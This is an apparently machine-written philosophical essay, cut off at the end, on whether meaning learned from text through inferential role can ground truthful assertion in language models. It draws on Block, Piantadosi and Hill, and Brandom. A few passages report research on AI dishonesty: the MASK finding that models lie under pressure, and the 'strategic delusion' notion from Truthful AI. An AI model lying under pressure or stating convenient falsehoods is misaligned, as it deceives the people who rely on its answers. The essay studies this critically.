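# Whether inferential role learned from text can ground truthful assertion in language models

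## What it takes for a model's sentence to be a truthful assertion

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and people rely on their output about medicine, law and geography. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether this output has meaning in the way human speech does. Some theories hold that a sentence's meaning consists in which sentences it follows from, which follow from it, and which it rules out. Text is full of evidence about these relations, so a model could perhaps learn meaning from text alone. Other theorists hold that words have meaning only through a connection to the world, which no amount of text can provide. The dispute affects whether anyone can build a truthful model, because a string of words without meaning is neither true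 nor false.

A model asked for the capital of Spain might output "Madrid is the capital of Spain". This output is a true sentence only if its words are about Madrid and Spain, and Madrid is the capital. It is an assertion only if the model puts it forward as true. An actor who speaks the same line on stage produces a true sentence without asserting anything. Truthfulness requires more than a true assertion, because an assertion can be true by luck, as when a quiz contestant guesses "Madrid" but could as easily have said "Barcelona".

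### What a model learns from

Training starts with tokens, the whole words or word fragments into which software cuts a text. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. At each position the model estimates the probability of every possible next token, given the tokens so far:

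$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Spain is Madrid". After the first five words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "Madrid" (treated here as one token). The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to "Madrid". A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To generate text, the trained model picks a probable next token, appends it, and runs again on the longer sequence.

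This loss does not measure whether Madrid is the capital of Spain. Had every writer in the corpus put "Barcelona", the same procedure would have pushed the probability towards "Barcelona". Still, a network that predicts text about Spain well may have come to represent a good deal about Spain, and only study of the trained network can settle whether it has. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a language model only predicts words and so has nothing to do with truth, because the objective that shaped a network is not a full account of what the network does.

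Prediction of text alone produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but follows instructions badly. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) illustrates the gap with two products: the public ignored GPT-3, for all its latent knowledge, and was astonished by ChatGPT, a fine-tuned version of it. Developers get from one to the other by post-training. They train the model further on example prompts with good responses. Then they commonly ask people to compare responses, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. As Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, write it, the reward model minimizes

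$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that people preferred, $y_l$ the one they liked less, $r_\theta$ the score, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If a rater knows some geography and prefers "Madrid" to "Barcelona", a fact about Spain has reached the model by a route other than the patterns in its corpus. The route is a noisy one, since raters can also prefer a confident falsehood.

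Leading models now learn from and work with much more than text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model reads detailed images and builds interactive 3D worlds, and Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 on operating a computer and on searching for information over many steps. The question about text still matters, because finding out what images, feedback and tools contribute requires knowing what text had already supplied. For many sentences, these additions probably help less than one might think. No photograph shows that Madrid is a capital, because that status rests on law and custom, and most people who know it learned it from a teacher, a book or a map.

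Researchers disagree on the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (August 2026) presents theorems supporting the sceptical view that text-only learners end up with impoverished representations of meaning because text omits the context in which people speak.

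### Truth conditions, reference and inferential role

The truth conditions of a sentence are the ways the world could be that would make it true. They differ from its truth value, which is whether it is true. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true today and would have been false in 1603, when Philip III kept his court at Valladolid. Someone who understands the sentence can tell which situations would make it true without knowing which situation is actual. According to truth-conditional semantics, the sentence's meaning is its truth conditions, which one can model as a function from possible worlds to "true" and "false".

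Reference explains how the parts of a sentence produce its truth conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines it as a relation between representational tokens, such as names, and objects or properties. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), a name contributes the object it stands for, and a verb phrase contributes a function from objects to truth values. In "Madrid is the capital of Spain", "Madrid" stands for a city, and "is the capital of Spain" stands for a function that returns "true" for that city and "false" for everything else. The truth value of the whole sentence is the value the function returns for the city. If "Madrid" in a model's output stands for nothing, the function has no input, and the sentence is neither true nor false.

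Terms with the same reference can still differ in meaning. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same stuff, yet a reasonable person can accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* attributes the difference to each term's inferential role, which is the part it plays in reasoning. On this theory, grasping "brother" means being prepared to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". Someone who grasps "capital" will likewise infer "Madrid is in Spain" from "Madrid is the capital of Spain", reject "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", and expect the government to sit in Madrid. That last expectation is part of the word's role even though it can fail, as it does for the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam and whose government sits in The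 Hague.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) put inference at the centre of the theory of meaning, but he held that the use of an expression includes more than inference. He distinguished three kinds of move, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. An entry transition leads from perception into language, as when a traveller comes up from the metro, recognizes the Puerta del Sol and says "This is Madrid". A transition within language leads from one sentence to another. These transitions include inferences that depend on what the words mean as well as on grammar, such as the one from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet". An exit transition leads from language into action, as when a diplomat announces "I shall go to the Spanish capital" and boards a train to Madrid.

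Text directly shows only the moves within language. A diary may contain the sentence "I came up the steps and saw the Puerta del Sol", but not the seeing that prompted it. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) describes the conversion of live speech into tokens as a flattening, which gives a learner direct access only to differences that affect the distribution of tokens. A human reader fills in the missing links to perception and action from experience. Theorists disagree about whether a model can reconstruct these links from their traces in text, and about whether it needs to. On "short-armed" theories of inferential role, moves within language fix meaning by themselves, while on "long-armed" theories perception and action also help to fix it. Sellars's theory was long-armed, so by his standard a text-only model misses two of the three dimensions of use, perception and action.

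Sellars also departed from the truth-conditional tradition by denying that reference and truth are relations between words and things. He held that for a sentence, being true is being correctly assertible under the rules of the language, together with whatever information those rules call for. He still tied language to the world through what he called picturing, which requires the plain factual statements people make when they observe and act to form a map of their surroundings. Gauker (2025) compares Sellars with Donald Davidson, the leading defender of truth-conditional semantics, and finds both accounts incomplete. In Gauker's view, Davidson's theory becomes unclear when he turns to how speakers understand their own language, and Sellars never explains clearly what his moves and transitions are. This makes Sellars's account hard to apply to machines, because nobody can say whether a model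 makes a move without knowing what counts as making one.

### Four steps from text to truthful assertion

The argument that a model could get from text to truthful assertion by way of inferential role has four steps:

1. Text yields inferential role. From the patterns in a corpus a model can learn what "Madrid is the capital of Spain" implies, supports and excludes.
2. Inferential role yields truth conditions. A sentence with that role is true if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain.
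3. A model can assert a sentence that has truth conditions.
4. A model's assertions can be truthful.

A sentence can meet some of the requirements for truthful assertion without meeting them all. A novelist can describe an invented kingdom well enough that readers draw all the right inferences about its capital, parliament and embassies, although no real city makes the sentences true. An actor on stage speaks sentences that have truth conditions but doesn't assert them, and a liar makes assertions that aren't truthful.

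A theory can consistently appeal to both inferential role and truth conditions, although Arai and Tsugawa present truth-conditional and inferential semantics as opposing approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates semantic theories, which specify what expressions mean, from metasemantic theories, which state the facts that make them mean it. A person can therefore say that the meaning of the Madrid sentence is its truth condition, and that the sentence has this truth condition because of its place in reasoning.

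Theorists disagree about how text could lead, through inferential role and then truth conditions, to assertion. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think that relations among concepts are largely enough for meaning. They accept that text yields inferential role, but they play down reference and leave truth conditions out of their account of meaning. Anyone who wants to call a model's output true still needs truth conditions. Robert Brandom locates meaning in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. He explains assertion first, as taking on a commitment, and derives the notion of truth from that practice. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think words inherit their reference from past use, so their account does not rely on inferential role. On their view, "Madrid" in a model's output would refer to Madrid because the word came from people who used it for Madrid. Emily Bender and Alexander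 Koller argue that text alone cannot supply meaning. They deny that anything a model extracts from text connects its sentences to the world, and so deny that those sentences have truth conditions. Millière and Buckner raise a doubt about the earlier step from text to inferential role, since statistical correlations among tokens might only simulate such roles.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's sentences could have truth conditions even if the model reasoned badly. This would not show that the model asserts those sentences or is truthful, because a sentence whose words inherit their reference can be true or false without anyone asserting it.

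### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, separates properties that everyday talk of "telling the truth" runs together. Write $S(p)$ for "the system states $p$" and $B(p)$ for "the system believes $p$". In simplified form, for every $p$:

- a truthful system satisfies $S(p) \rightarrow p$
- an honest system satisfies $S(p) \rightarrow B(p)$
- an undeluded system satisfies $B(p) \rightarrow p$

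A system that is honest and free of delusion is truthful, but a truthful system need not be both, because it can state truths it does not believe. Since truthfulness does not depend on belief, people can judge whether a machine is truthful without first deciding whether it has beliefs. The paper likewise avoids relying on belief when it treats AI "lies" as falsehoods that some process has actively selected for. In practice, people ask for reliability rather than perfection, since even the best experts sometimes make mistakes.

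A system that states nothing is trivially truthful and honest, so neither property measures knowledge. Evans notes that a truthful system may give vague answers or refuse to answer, though it is most useful when it is also knowledgeable and candid. Factual accuracy, the share of a model's statements that are true, comes closer to measuring knowledge when a test requires a statement on every question and counts a refusal as an error.

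In a test of this kind on the capitals of 200 countries, a model might answer every question in the same confident tone, get 180 right and make up the other 20. It would be 90 percent accurate. But it would not be truthful, because it does not reliably avoid falsehood, and it would not be honest, because in 20 cases it states something that it does not represent as true.

A model's output can be truthful without being accurate or honest. Suppose a model's internal states represent Barcelona as the capital of Spain, and a developer adds a filter. For ten countries, including Spain, the filter replaces the model's answer with the capital listed in an atlas, and for the rest it withholds the answer. Everything that reaches the user is true, but the output is not accurate, because it scores only 10 out of 200, and not honest, because the answer about Spain contradicts what the model represents.

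A model can also be honest without saying something true. If someone had shuffled the capitals throughout its training text, the model might output "Barcelona", represent it as true, and be wrong about nearly every other country's capital. *Truthful AI* discusses a related but more worrying case called "strategic delusion", in which a system honestly states falsehoods because believing them is useful to someone or to the system itself.

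Real models can also be accurate without being honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately in a range of models and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most of the leading models at the time scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. The team argues that many supposed tests of honesty had been measuring accuracy.

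Testing whether a model is honest requires an independent way to tell what it represents as true, and researchers often have none. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty has no operational definition in such cases. Anyone can check "Madrid is the capital of Spain" in an atlas, but checking whether a model was honest in outputting it requires finding out what the model represents about Madrid.

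## The view that relations among concepts are enough for meaning

A state inside a model can represent something about Madrid only if it has content. Conceptual role semantics, a family of theories, extends the idea of inferential role from words to thoughts, and so offers an account of where a state's content comes from.

### Learning force, mass and acceleration together

In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman (1987) treats the use of symbols in calculation as basic and their use in communication as secondary. Someone adding up a column of figures, for example, uses numerals to work out the total and may never tell anyone what it is. On this view, a word gets its meaning from the concept it expresses, and the concept gets its content from its role in perception, inference and action. The concept expressed by "and" gets its content almost entirely from its role in inference.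 A concept expresses conjunction if a thinker who accepts P and accepts Q is disposed to accept their compound, and a thinker who accepts the compound is disposed to accept each part.

Words like "and" suit the theory unusually well, since they do not refer to things in the world, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out. Physics provides a harder test. Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recalls meeting "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once in a first physics course. Nobody defined these terms in everyday words, because no such definitions exist. Block learned how the new terms bear on one another, how some of them bear on familiar words, and how to get the right numbers when solving problems. Newton's second law gives one of these relations:

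$$f = m \cdot a$$

Newton's second law, F = ma, constrains force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. A student who knows that a 2-kilogram trolley is accelerating at 3 metres per second squared can infer that the force is 6 newtons and that the same force would give a 4-kilogram trolley half the acceleration. On Block's theory, a student who can use the terms in this way has learned what they mean. Textbooks contain the law and thousands of worked problems, so a language model could learn much of this from text.

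Harman and Block disagree about how far a concept's role extends. Harman's roles are "long-armed", meaning that they extend into the world, so part of what makes a concept the concept of red is its involvement in seeing red objects. Block limits roles to what happens inside the body, for a reason drawn from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and pools is XYZ, a compound other than H₂O. Block imagines noticing that his trousers are on fire, thinking that water puts out fires, and jumping into a swimming pool. His twin reasons in the same words and jumps too. The same reasoning explains both jumps, even though Block's thought is about H₂O and his twin's is about XYZ.

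Block therefore splits meaning into two factors. The first, narrow meaning, is the role a word plays inside the head, which the twins share. The second determines what the words refer to and what would make the sentences true. Block leaves its details to another theory, perhaps one on which "water" refers to whatever substance has the right causal connection to people's use of the word.

Harman uses a word's role to explain both its place in reasoning and what it refers to. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to elms when they say "elm". Harman explains this by counting the word's role in experts' minds as part of its role for everyone else. Block replies that once Harman's roles cover everything a theory of reference would, his theory and Harman's differ only in how they divide up the same facts. Neither theory treats relations among sentences as enough to give "water"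 its full meaning.

### Piantadosi and Hill's argument about language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply conceptual role semantics to networks that learn from text. They respond to Bender and Koller, who imagine an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on people but could not pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but deny that this makes the word meaningless to it.

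They first argue that reference does not determine meaning. People understand "justice" and "wit", which have no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which could not have one. They can also reason that a King of San Francisco would presumably live in the Presidio. These examples show that a phrase can be meaningful without referring to anything, but they show less about the words that make up such phrases. No accordion is the size of an aphid, but anyone who knows what "aphid" and "accordion" refer to can work out what an aphid-sized accordion would be. Someone who explains meaning by reference can accept this example, though "justice" is harder to explain this way.

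Piantadosi and Hill's next example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considers these possibilities when learning the word, but people still recognize each as a stamp because one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards became a new way to pay, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the links to payment, letters and delivery define the concept, and they add that having the right links "allows you to determine the reference".

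This last claim is plausible for stamps, since a stamp is whatever does a certain job in a postal system, but it is less plausible for water. If Putnam is right, XYZ isn't water even though it does every job on Twin Earth that water does here.

Piantadosi and Hill also apply this view to models. They hold that a model has acquired part of the role of "stamp" if it assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that the letters can be delivered. A role consists in how internal states relate to one another, so the evidence for it has to come from those states. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies of them, including one in which a text-trained model recovered the layout of colour space. Millière and Buckner are more cautious. They consider it debatable whether similarities among a model's internal vectors amount to conceptual roles, which traditionally involve complex patterns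 of inference within something like a mental theory. Block's version also assumes that thoughts have parts that recombine as words do, and he was content for it to be a theory of human meaning only. Extending it to a model requires evidence that the model's states have such parts.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text may contain enough information for a learner to recover conceptual roles because human conceptual roles produced the text. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, a learner may be able to infer the structure of human thinking from text. Text is a low-dimensional projection of that thinking, as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object.

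They support this with a result about dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. The state of a swinging pendulum has two dimensions, angle and velocity. Suppose an instrument records only the angle, $x(t)$. A single reading of zero does not show whether the pendulum is moving left or right, but a reading from a moment earlier does. More generally, one can replace the missing dimensions with delayed readings of the same signal:

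$$\left(x(t),\; x(t-\tau),\; x(t-2\tau),\; \ldots\right)$$

Packard and colleagues showed in 1980 that this method can rebuild the geometry of a multi-dimensional system from a one-dimensional signal. Floris Takens proved more generally that if the states form a smooth, bounded space of $d$ dimensions, $2d+1$ readings are typically enough to give a faithful copy of that space.

The analogy is limited because the theorem assumes that each state determines the next and that the signal depends on the whole state, whereas writers leave out what their readers already know, and they also lie and invent. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that some properties of meaning may be recoverable, and that intuition is a poor guide to which ones. Even a perfect reconstruction would have another limit. An ideal pendulum making small swings obeys the same equation as a simple electrical circuit with a coil and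 a capacitor. The two can produce identical signals, so we can't tell from the rebuilt geometry which of them produced the signal. A model might similarly recover how human concepts relate without recovering what they are about. A defender could reply that language has vastly more structure than a pendulum, so far fewer alternatives would fit.

Piantadosi and Hill also point to AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold often arranges a protein's side chains correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never encountered one. This is good evidence that a network can infer structure missing from its data, but weaker evidence about text, because AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, which already have the connection to the world that critics say text lacks.

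Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, as colour is. They also think that meaning grows by degrees. "Water" meant something before anyone knew about H₂O, and the discovery enriched the concept by linking it to others, such as hydrogen. On this view, images or actions could likewise enrich the meaning that a model's words already have. More recently, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents their proposal as a way to find meaning in model outputs, but notes that externalists would ask for embodied action, social participation or inquiry that aims at truth.

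### What a role leaves open about truth

Block reports an old objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that fits language models well. Suppose the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" is an instruction to check whether the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo" occurs in a certain book in the New York Public Library. Then the question would be about a sentence in a book, not about Napoleon. Block replies that the procedure gives only the narrow meaning, and that the second factor connects the name to the man.

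This reply has a consequence for truth, which Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, draws out. He imagines a Twin Earth on which the physicist Richard Feynman's counterpart is a front man for a shy genius who feeds him his lines. "Feynman was a genius" plays the same role in Block's reasoning as in his twin's, but it is true here and false there. Block concludes that narrow contents are never true and have no truth conditions. What they do have is a way of yielding truth conditions once an environment is given:

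$$\text{role} + \text{environment} \longrightarrow \text{truth conditions}$$

A word's inferential role determines how it refers. Suppose that Moses did none of the things in the Bible, and was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. Most people would say that Moses hadn't done those things, not that he had never existed. Block infers that people use the name for whoever stands in the right causal relation to it, rather than for whoever fits the stories. The name's role thus determines what kind of connection matters, and history determines which man it leads to. Piantadosi and Hill go further, saying that the right relations among concepts determine the reference itself.

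The inferences that define "and" determine how the truth of "P and Q" depends on the truth of its parts, provided those inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. "P and Q" must then be true when both parts are true, and cannot be true when either part is false. But this gives "P and Q" truth conditions only if P and Q already have them.

Adding a second factor raises the question of what holds the two factors together. Fodor and Ernest Lepore ask why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" and yet be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, answers that nothing in his theory restricts which roles can go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces the same question. This is a fair defence of the two-factor theory against its rivals, but it doesn't justify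 concluding from a model's good reasoning about water that the model's sentences are about water.

Two other proposals try to avoid the gap. On the first, phrases refer to the world as language users conceive it, not to the world itself. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) places inferential role semantics in this tradition and considers it a better fit for language models than theories that tie words directly to the world. But if a model conceives of Barcelona as the capital of Spain, then "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is true of Spain as the model conceives it, and the model has made no mistake. The second proposal is deflationism about truth, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a natural partner for conceptual role semantics. Deflationists hold that there is nothing more to truth than the schema "the proposition that p is true if and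 only if p", so anyone who can state what a sentence says can trivially state its truth conditions. But someone must first establish what the sentence says, and Block's Feynman case suggests that narrow role does not settle this.

### Holism and two models with different training text

Suppose model A learns from ordinary modern text, and model B learns from an otherwise identical copy in which "Barcelona" replaces "Madrid" wherever a writer named Madrid as the capital of Spain. A outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and B outputs "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". Intuitively, the models contradict each other and B is wrong.

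If every inference contributes to meaning, we cannot reach this verdict. A infers "the capital of Spain" from "Madrid" and B does not, so "Madrid", "capital" and "Spain" have different meanings for A and B. B's sentence therefore doesn't contradict A's. Retraining B on the original text wouldn't correct an error either, because it would give B's words new meanings.

Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, trace this result, known as holism, to two premises. Inferential relations at least partly constitute a word's meaning, and no principled line separates the relations that do so from the relations that don't. Among people, the results would be that no two speakers ever share a belief and that nobody ever changes their mind. Hartry Field's version of conceptual role semantics shows how demanding sameness of role can be. For Field, sentences $s$ and $t$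 have the same role for a thinker if and only if

$$P(s \mid r) = P(t \mid r) \quad \text{for every sentence } r$$

where $P(s \mid r)$ is how confident the thinker would be in $s$ given $r$. A single unequal pair is enough to make the roles differ. Field's probabilities measure confidence that a sentence is true, so they are not the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token.

Fodor and Lepore regard holism as a familiar worry and raise a newer one. The meaning of "brown cow" should depend only on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and on grammar. But someone might think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking that cows or brown things in general are, and then the inferential role of "brown cow" depends on more than the roles of its parts. Block replies that the role of "cow" can include "dangerous if brown", so that the role of the phrase again depends only on its parts.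 This makes beliefs about brown cows part of what "cow" means, which again raises the question of whether every inference involving a word is part of its meaning.

One way out, Block suggests, is to replace the choice between "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of confidence. A and B agree on almost every inference, including that Madrid is in Spain and that a capital is usually a seat of government, so their words are similar enough in meaning for them to disagree about which city is the capital.

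Critics ask how anyone could measure this similarity without assuming sameness of meaning. Two thinkers share the inference from "snake" to "animal" only if they mean the same by "snake" and "animal". In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) offer a measure that starts from word counts. In their toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", 77 times near "bark" and 3 times near "wing". The counts for "cat" are 48, 4 and 2, and for "bird" 0, 10 and 47. Each word's counts form a vector, and the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". To compare models, one checks whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in each.

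Grindrod and colleagues used this method to see how meanings shift as a corpus grows. They added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words to a 522,000-word novel by Gertrude Stein, and also worked with a much larger corpus drawn from Wikipedia and a philosophy encyclopedia. They found that a word's meaning is stable roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use the word. "Madrid" is a common word, so by this measure its meaning should differ little between A and B. But the measure tracks which words occur near each other, which is a rough guide to inference, since "safe" and "dangerous" occur in similar contexts but support opposite conclusions.

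Similarity of role also leaves some cases of error undecided. Suppose model C learns from text in which the two city names are swapped throughout, so that "Barcelona" is inland and contains the Prado. Judged by role, C's "Barcelona" matches A's "Madrid", and C is right to call it the capital. Between B's corpus and C's, there could be a series of corpora, each with more of the names swapped. Similarity of role does not determine where in this series a model stops having a false belief about Barcelona and starts using the name differently.

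Another response is to say that only some inferences fix meaning. The traditional candidates are analytic inferences, which are valid purely because of what the words mean, like the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that no principled line separates these from the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reply from Paul Boghossian: if there are no facts about which statements are analytic, there are no facts about synonymy, and so none about meaning, which would be a problem for every theory of meaning. Block objects on more practical grounds that there are too few analytic inferences. Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, dogs are animals and grown-up puppies, and nothing in this pattern distinguishes "cat" from "dog". Paul Horwich instead holds that meaning is fixed by the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. His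 criterion at least suggests an experiment in which researchers alter one regularity in a model and see how many others change with it.

A privileged set of inferences gives the intuitive result for "capital" in models A and B. Both models infer "x is in y" from "x is the capital of y", and if only inferences like this one fix the word's meaning, they mean the same by it and disagree about Spain. Names are harder to account for this way. Saul Kripke argued that someone can understand "Aristotle" while doubting that he taught Alexander the Great, or any other description of him. If "Madrid" works the same way, the privileged sets for "Madrid" and "Barcelona" are both empty, so they can't be what makes one name refer to Madrid and the other to Barcelona.

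Block's own answer to holism uses his second factor. When someone first asserts and later denies "Toads cause warts", Block compares the truth conditions of the two statements and ignores the change in narrow role. By this standard A and B contradict each other, provided "Madrid" refers to the same city in both their outputs.

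## The view that meaning is a place in the practice of giving reasons

*An Inferentialist Approach to Semantics* (Peregrin, 2008) uses chess to explain how rules could give words their meaning. A chess piece is a bishop because of the rules for moving it, whatever its shape and whoever is playing. A beginner who pushes a bishop straight up the board makes an illegal move, but the piece is still a bishop. On Block's theory, a word's narrow meaning depends instead on how a thinker actually reasons with it, so a thinker who reasons oddly may mean something else by the word.

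The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who builds on Sellars, thinks that meaning depends on rules like those of chess. Speakers hold one another to these rules even when some speakers break them. Model B was trained on altered text that named Barcelona as the capital of Spain. On this view, if B's output counts as a move in English at all, "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" means the same from B as from anyone else, and B is wrong.

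### Commitment, entitlement and keeping score

Sellars's inference from rain to wet streets is a material inference, one that is good because of what the words mean. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, contrasts it with "It is raining, so the streets will be dry", which has the same logical form but is bad. Sellars thought the good inference didn't need the hidden premise a logician might add, "Whenever it rains, the streets get wet", and Brandom agrees. In Brandom's view, people draw material inferences first, and logical words let them talk about those inferences. Someone who says "If it is raining, the streets will be wet" turns an inference people already make into a claim they can dispute.

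In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom explains where the rules for inference come from by describing assertion as a move in a game. If Ana says "The swatch is red", she commits herself to that claim and also to "The swatch is coloured", even if she never thinks of the second claim. A parrot can make the same sounds, but nobody takes it to have committed itself to anything, because it has no idea what follows from them. Ana also owes her listeners a reason if they ask for one. They will count her as entitled to her claim if she looked at the swatch, but if she guessed, she is committed to the claim without being entitled to it.

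Ana's listeners therefore keep score of what she is committed to and which of those commitments she is entitled to. Brandom uses commitment and entitlement to define incompatibility. "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green" are incompatible because commitment to either one rules out entitlement to the other. If Ana asserts both, she is committed to both but entitled to neither.

From these materials Brandom gets three kinds of inference. Some pass on commitment, as from "red" to "coloured", and generalize deduction. Others pass on only entitlement and generalize induction: dark clouds might entitle Ana to predict rain without obliging her to. The strictest kind rests on incompatibility. If $\mathrm{Inc}(p)$ is the set of claims incompatible with $p$, then

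$$p \text{ entails } q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathrm{Inc}(q) \subseteq \mathrm{Inc}(p)$$

"The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because every claim that rules out red also rules out vermilion. The reverse entailment fails because "The swatch is crimson" rules out vermilion but not red.

In a more recent lecture, *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom (2025) adopts Harman's warning that people need not conclude whatever their premises imply. Someone who accepts "p" and "if p then q" may have overwhelming evidence against q, and should then give up one of the premises rather than conclude q. Brandom therefore defines premises as implying a conclusion when nobody can be entitled to accept all the premises and reject the conclusion. By this definition, a model's tendency to output q after p does not show that it treats p as implying q. The model would also have to treat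 accepting p and rejecting q as a mistake.

### Four sentences about Madrid

Brandom and the philosopher Ulf Hlobil have developed a way to record such relations, which the Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) explains with an example about a cat. "It's a cat" is a good reason for "It has four legs" until someone adds "It lost a leg". The same method works for four sentences about Madrid:

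- M: Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- S: Madrid is in Spain.
- G: The Spanish government sits in Madrid.
- V: The Spanish government sits in Valladolid.

These sentences form sixteen sets, counting the empty one. Suppose the speakers' rules allow a government only one seat. Then the four sets that contain both G and V, namely {G, V}, {M, G, V}, {S, G, V} and {M, S, G, V}, are incoherent. Nobody can be entitled to accept every sentence in an incoherent set. The other twelve sets are coherent. Suppose also that a capital must be in its own country, that governments normally sit in the capital, and that they normally sit in their own country. For each sentence, the table lists the coherent sets that imply it but do not already contain it.

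| Sentence | Coherent sets that imply it |
|---|---|
| M | {G}, {S, G} |
| S | {M}, {G}, {M, G}, {M, V} |
| G | {M}, {M, S} |
| V | none |

Adding V to M defeats the inference to G. With a wavy turnstile for "implies", as Hlobil and Brandom write it:

$$M \mathrel{|\!\sim} G \qquad \text{but not} \qquad M, V \mathrel{|\!\sim} G$$

A speaker who accepts M and rejects G breaks the rules unless they also accept something like V, which explains why the usual expectation fails, much as it fails for Amsterdam and The Hague. Adding V defeats the inference from M to G but not the one from M to S. In classical logic, adding a premise can never invalidate an inference, so a logician would have to write every exception into the premises in advance.

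A complete record would also cover sets of rejected sentences, so it would have 256 entries, one for each pairing of a set of accepted sentences with a set of rejected ones. Allen explains that Hlobil and Brandom impose only one condition, which is that accepting and rejecting the same sentence is always incoherent. The speakers' practice determines all the other entries. On this view, the meaning of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is its place in a record like this one that covers the whole language.

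### What "true" and "refers" do

The four sentences have a place in reasoning, but nothing so far mentions truth or reference. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, summarizes Brandom's programme as an attempt to build semantics on material validity and incompatibility instead of on reference and truth. Brandom therefore has to explain what people are doing when they call a sentence true or say what a word refers to.

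His account of "true" develops the prosentential theory, on which "That is true" stands in for a sentence much as "she" stands in for a name. If Ana says "Chicago is large" and Ben replies "That is true", Ben makes the same claim. He also acknowledges that Ana made it, which he would not do by saying "Chicago is large". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth*, one of the theory's main claims is that calling a statement true does not ascribe a substantive property to it.

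People can repeat a sentence instead of calling it true, but they need the word "true" when they can't repeat what someone said. A patient who says "Everything in this leaflet is true" commits to every claim in it, including those on pages the patient hasn't read. *Anaphoric Deflationism and Theories of Meaning* (Löwenstein, 2010) describes the resulting position as one on which truth and reference help people express things but never explain meaning.

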